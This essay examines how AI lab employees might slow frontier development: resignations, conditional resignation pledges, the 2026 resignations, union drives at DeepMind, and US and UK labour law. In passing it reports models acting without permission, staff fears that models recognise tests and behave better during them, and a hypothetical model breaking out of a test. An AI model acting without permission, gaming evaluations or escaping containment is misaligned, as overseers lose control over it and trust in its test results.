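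The argument even covers people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sets out this case fairly before disagreeing with it. A lab has to make a model behave acceptably before selling it, so alignment researchers may speed the lab up. If their methods then fail on far more capable systems, their work will have brought no lasting safety. It may also have prevented a smaller accident that would have frightened governments into acting.

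The blogger Scott Alexander grouped such views under the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in his essay "Against SURA" on the online forum LessWrong. He defines SURA as the view that employees who worry about alignment should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more powerful, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. On this view, companies and countries should also stop, even if they expect everyone else to carry on.

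### The case for staying

Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on what the more careful companies do if the race continues. Those companies would need to be ahead and to use their lead to work on safety, which nobody inside will insist on if everyone who worries about the danger has left by then.

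Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point. He still expects moderate versions of SURA to help on balance, even if the race goes on, though he is unsure. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects more fundamentally in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He sees little practical difference between Alexander's fallback plan and open nationalism about AI, since under both, the good side should accelerate before the bad side catches up. He thinks people should act in ways that would still turn out well if everyone did the same, and a race among labs that each consider themselves the responsible one fails that test.

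Alexander answered that he too preferred bargaining. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

Employees could press their company to pause without asking it to leave the field to its rivals for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes such a pause, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if no other company follows.

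For an individual, the usual reason to stay is that somebody else will take the job. Halberstadt thinks the labs have plenty of excellent applicants, so a safety researcher who turns down a post doesn't slow them down and makes room for someone who cares less about safety. A commenter responded that if the replacement is just as good, the worried researcher can leave without harming safety and join an outside group such as the evaluator METR, which is short of good people. Halberstadt replied that the replacement would be equally talented but would work on whatever helped the company ship its next model.

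He also concedes that his reasoning seems to justify taking a job making AI more powerful, and he has no clear-cut reason why it doesn't.

### What one resignation changes

Suppose, for illustration, a lab has 1,000 researchers. One of them spends 80 per cent of her time making models more capable and 20 per cent on safety checks that nobody ordered. She resigns, and the lab takes three months to replace her. Her successor is 95 per cent as productive, but spends only 5 per cent of his time on safety.

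In a full year the successor does 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, person-years of capability work, compared with her 0.80. The lab therefore gets more capability work than before, although he is less productive, and the safety work done in that post falls from 0.20 person-years to about 0.05. The three-month gap delays the lab, but he makes up the lost capability work about two years after he starts. Her departure slows the lab permanently only if her successor spends more than about 16 per cent of his time on safety.

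The answer depends on what the departing employee worked on. If she and her successor both worked only on capabilities, the lab would lose 0.05 person-years of work annually and no safety work. The worry that a less careful person will take over is therefore strongest for employees who have some freedom to put safety first, and weak for those who work only on capabilities.

Now suppose that fifty such people leave together. The lab has to go further down its list of candidates, so assume that each post takes nine months on average to fill and that the newcomers are 85 per cent as productive. They too spend 5 per cent of their time on safety.

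| Change in person-years of work | One leaves | Fifty leave together |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work, first year | −0.12 | −30 |
| Safety work, first year | −0.16 | −9.5 |
| Capability work, each later year | +0.10 | +0.4 |
| Safety work, each later year | −0.15 | −7.9 |

In the first year, one resignation delays the lab's capability research by a little over an hour, and fifty together delay it by about 12 days. The delay grows far more than fiftyfold because the lab cannot replace so many people quickly. But 12 days is still short, and the lab also loses most of the safety work those fifty people were doing. To restrain a lab, a mass departure has to work mainly through the fear it causes beforehand or the attention it attracts afterwards.

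### Leaving only if something happens

In a conditional pledge, employees promise to leave if a stated event occurs. This is attractive because, if the pledge works, nobody leaves and the lab keeps its safety staff.

Suppose fifty employees threaten to resign if their lab releases a model that has failed a safety test. If losing each of them would cost the lab $10 million, a figure between an ordinary specialist's pay and the largest offers of 2025, losing all fifty would cost $500 million. If the release would earn the lab $300 million, management should hold the model back, provided it expects at least 30 of them to resign. A single employee making the same threat puts only $10 million at stake, so management can ignore it.

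OpenAI's staff have shown that a threat to resign en masse can work. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He returned within five days. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs, they were nearly unanimous, and many stood to lose money if the company collapsed. People who want a lab to slow down have none of these advantages. The nearest precedent for a threat over a product is the strike that Liz Fong-Jones proposed over Dragonfly, and Google never tested that threat.

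The event also has to be hard to dispute. Irving points out that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, so he doubts that a conditional pause is simpler to agree on than a plain one. Fifty employees would have the same trouble with a promise to leave "if the company becomes reckless", since each would decide separately whether it had. "If the company releases a model that failed its published safety test" is a much better condition, though managers could rewrite the test. Halberstadt advises people to announce their red lines before they take the job, so that friends can hold them to their word. The drawback is that managers then also know which employees to exclude from sensitive meetings.

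### The resignations of September and October 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were locked in a race, which they justified by believing that nobody else would be as responsible.

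Researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time, colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with the researcher who left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were.

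paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's thread within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing. After the Hugging Face break-in and AI's striking advances in mathematics, people outside the industry were ready to be alarmed. Hubinger and Marks probably helped too, because they made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled man. In that case the episode owed its force to a combination of someone who left and others who stayed and could vouch for what he said. It is not something the next person to resign can count on repeating.

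The effect on Anthropic's conduct is harder to find. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published his September essay within days. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, say the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the public attention the resignation had attracted. Coxon may have hastened the essay and its commitment to let in outside evaluators, but Amodei gave other reasons for them.

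Coxon's departure cannot have caused the partial training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which began earlier. The companies were investigating incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Nolan links the pauses partly to the July statement by lab employees, though the incidents alone would explain them. Meanwhile, OpenAI started training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

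In terms of the example above, Coxon's resignation was a relatively small loss for safety, because pretraining makes models more capable. David Robinson's departure from OpenAI was a greater loss, because he had led transparency work on its safety team. In early October he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but could no longer rely on it. He wanted layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster.

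OpenAI replied that it was already tightening the security of its test systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It announced no new measures in response to Robinson. That same week it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests, but there is no sign that he influenced the decision.

### What dissenters inside the labs obtained

Some employees who stayed got more from their company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) described a small group of elite researchers who openly challenged OpenAI's executives and whom the company could hardly do without. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.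 OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

OpenAI disputed that account of its motives. A spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate but ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. Sources close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation: executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. The donation is better evidence of staff influence, because the researchers had objected to that particular group. One source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which at least suggests that people in Washington thought they had power.

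Brockman's money and OpenAI's position on two bills are political matters, though, and neither required the company to train a model more slowly. The dissenters had made much less progress on slowing training by late November, when Axios published a report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays the report's findings that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and that their leaders cared too much about winning. Some wanted all new training to stop. Staff particularly worried that models could tell when people were testing them and behave better during the tests.

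Both companies had staggered some releases because of their models' hacking abilities. They kept training more powerful models, and the November report led to no known change.

### Why some staff turned to unions

Unlike a researcher whom rivals would pay hundreds of millions of dollars, most employees can't argue with a chief executive alone, and their bargaining position has been getting worse. JS Tan, an organiser interviewed in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), dates the decline to 2022. Until then, tech workers who disliked a job could easily find another, so employers indulged them. Higher interest rates then made companies less willing to spend on staff, and Tan argues that many employers also set out to regain control of a workforce they considered too political.

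Google's American staff had already formed a union. The Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, appeared in January 2021 with just over 400 members and accepts contractors as well as employees. Sum and colleagues explain that it is a minority union, which people join voluntarily without a majority of the workplace behind them, and that it cannot negotiate a collective agreement for everyone. A union in the United States normally has to win a majority vote at a particular employer to do that.

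Small groups of contractors within the Alphabet union have won votes to unionise, with mixed results. Those working on YouTube Music for the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionise in 2023. The following March, Cognizant told them their jobs were ending. Google said they were not its employees and that a contract had simply expired.

The most ambitious attempt to organise among the people who build frontier models is at Google DeepMind in London. About 300 staff there began organising with the Communication Workers Union in 2025, after Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. In May 2026 staff voted to seek recognition for both that union and Unite. Meetings with the company produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles recognition disputes, to allow a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff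 Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing *Wired*, puts the number of staff covered at roughly 1,000. A union officer accused management of treating the talks as box-ticking, while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had also listened to opponents of the union.

Steinhorn (2026) gives the number as 1,200 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, and reported on 1 December that the vote was expected soon. The organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially ones that would let armed forces automate killing. They told her that DeepMind is so anxious about losing researchers that it has made no layoffs in years. They also want a union in place before the company can claim that AI has made them replaceable. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the drive before she resigned over military contracts, thinks a strike would hurt any lab because its models need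 constant upkeep. Steinhorn's interviewees all support the union, so they may overestimate its strength.

British law now gives unions a right to enter workplaces, which has made recruiting easier. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let a third union, Prospect, sign up staff in its offices.

The DeepMind campaign is about military use. One of its supporters told Steinhorn that American lab employees worry more about AI's threat to humanity, and that this worry might start a union movement there. If it does, the organisers will be working under labour law that was written for other grievances.

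### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. If five engineers complain together that their hours are dangerous, the company may not fire them for it. But the law excludes supervisors and managers, so the heads of research teams, who have the most leverage, often have no protection.

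The protection covers people's interests as employees. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workers may pursue those interests outside the workplace, for instance by campaigning about legislation, but that the connection with their jobs can be too weak for the protection to apply. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the law did not protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they were acting for the patients' comfort and not to improve their own working conditions. Researchers who warn that a model endangers the public are in much the same position.

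Employees who publicly criticise their company's product also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. A company could argue that a public thread calling its models reckless is the same kind of attack. American employers must bargain with unions over wages and hours, but not over what they make.

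Staff can improve their chances by tying the danger to their own jobs. They could demand that nobody be punished for declining to work on an unsafe model, which concerns discipline and duties, rather than that the company stop training it, which concerns the business. It is uncertain how the current National Labor Relations Board would treat the first demand. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that the board has a Republican majority and may overturn some existing precedents. It describes student workers who gave up their own case to avoid endangering a ruling that protects others. Lab employees who brought a weak test case could also leave their colleagues worse off.

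### What British law protects

DeepMind's management argues that a union could negotiate only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies staff work on. This is roughly right about what the unions can force the company to negotiate. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays. It may agree to discuss other matters, so winning the right to refuse projects would depend on the unions' ability to put pressure on the company.

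A union's ultimate means of pressure is a strike, but British law protects it from being sued over one only if the strike concerns a trade dispute, which must be wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, discipline, or how work is shared out. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members refuse to work on such broadcasts.

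DeepMind's organisers are asking for something very similar. They could not be sure of winning, because a senior judge later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a dispute about employment terms simply by demanding that the employer write it into contracts. But they would have a much better case than a union that went on strike to make Google leave the Pentagon's networks or stop training Gemini.

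British law also gives some protection to an individual who acts alone. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from a danger that the employee reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. A researcher who refused to run a test because the model seemed likely to break out of it that day might try the same argument. The argument would be hard to make about a disaster expected at some point in the next ten years, because the danger must be imminent.
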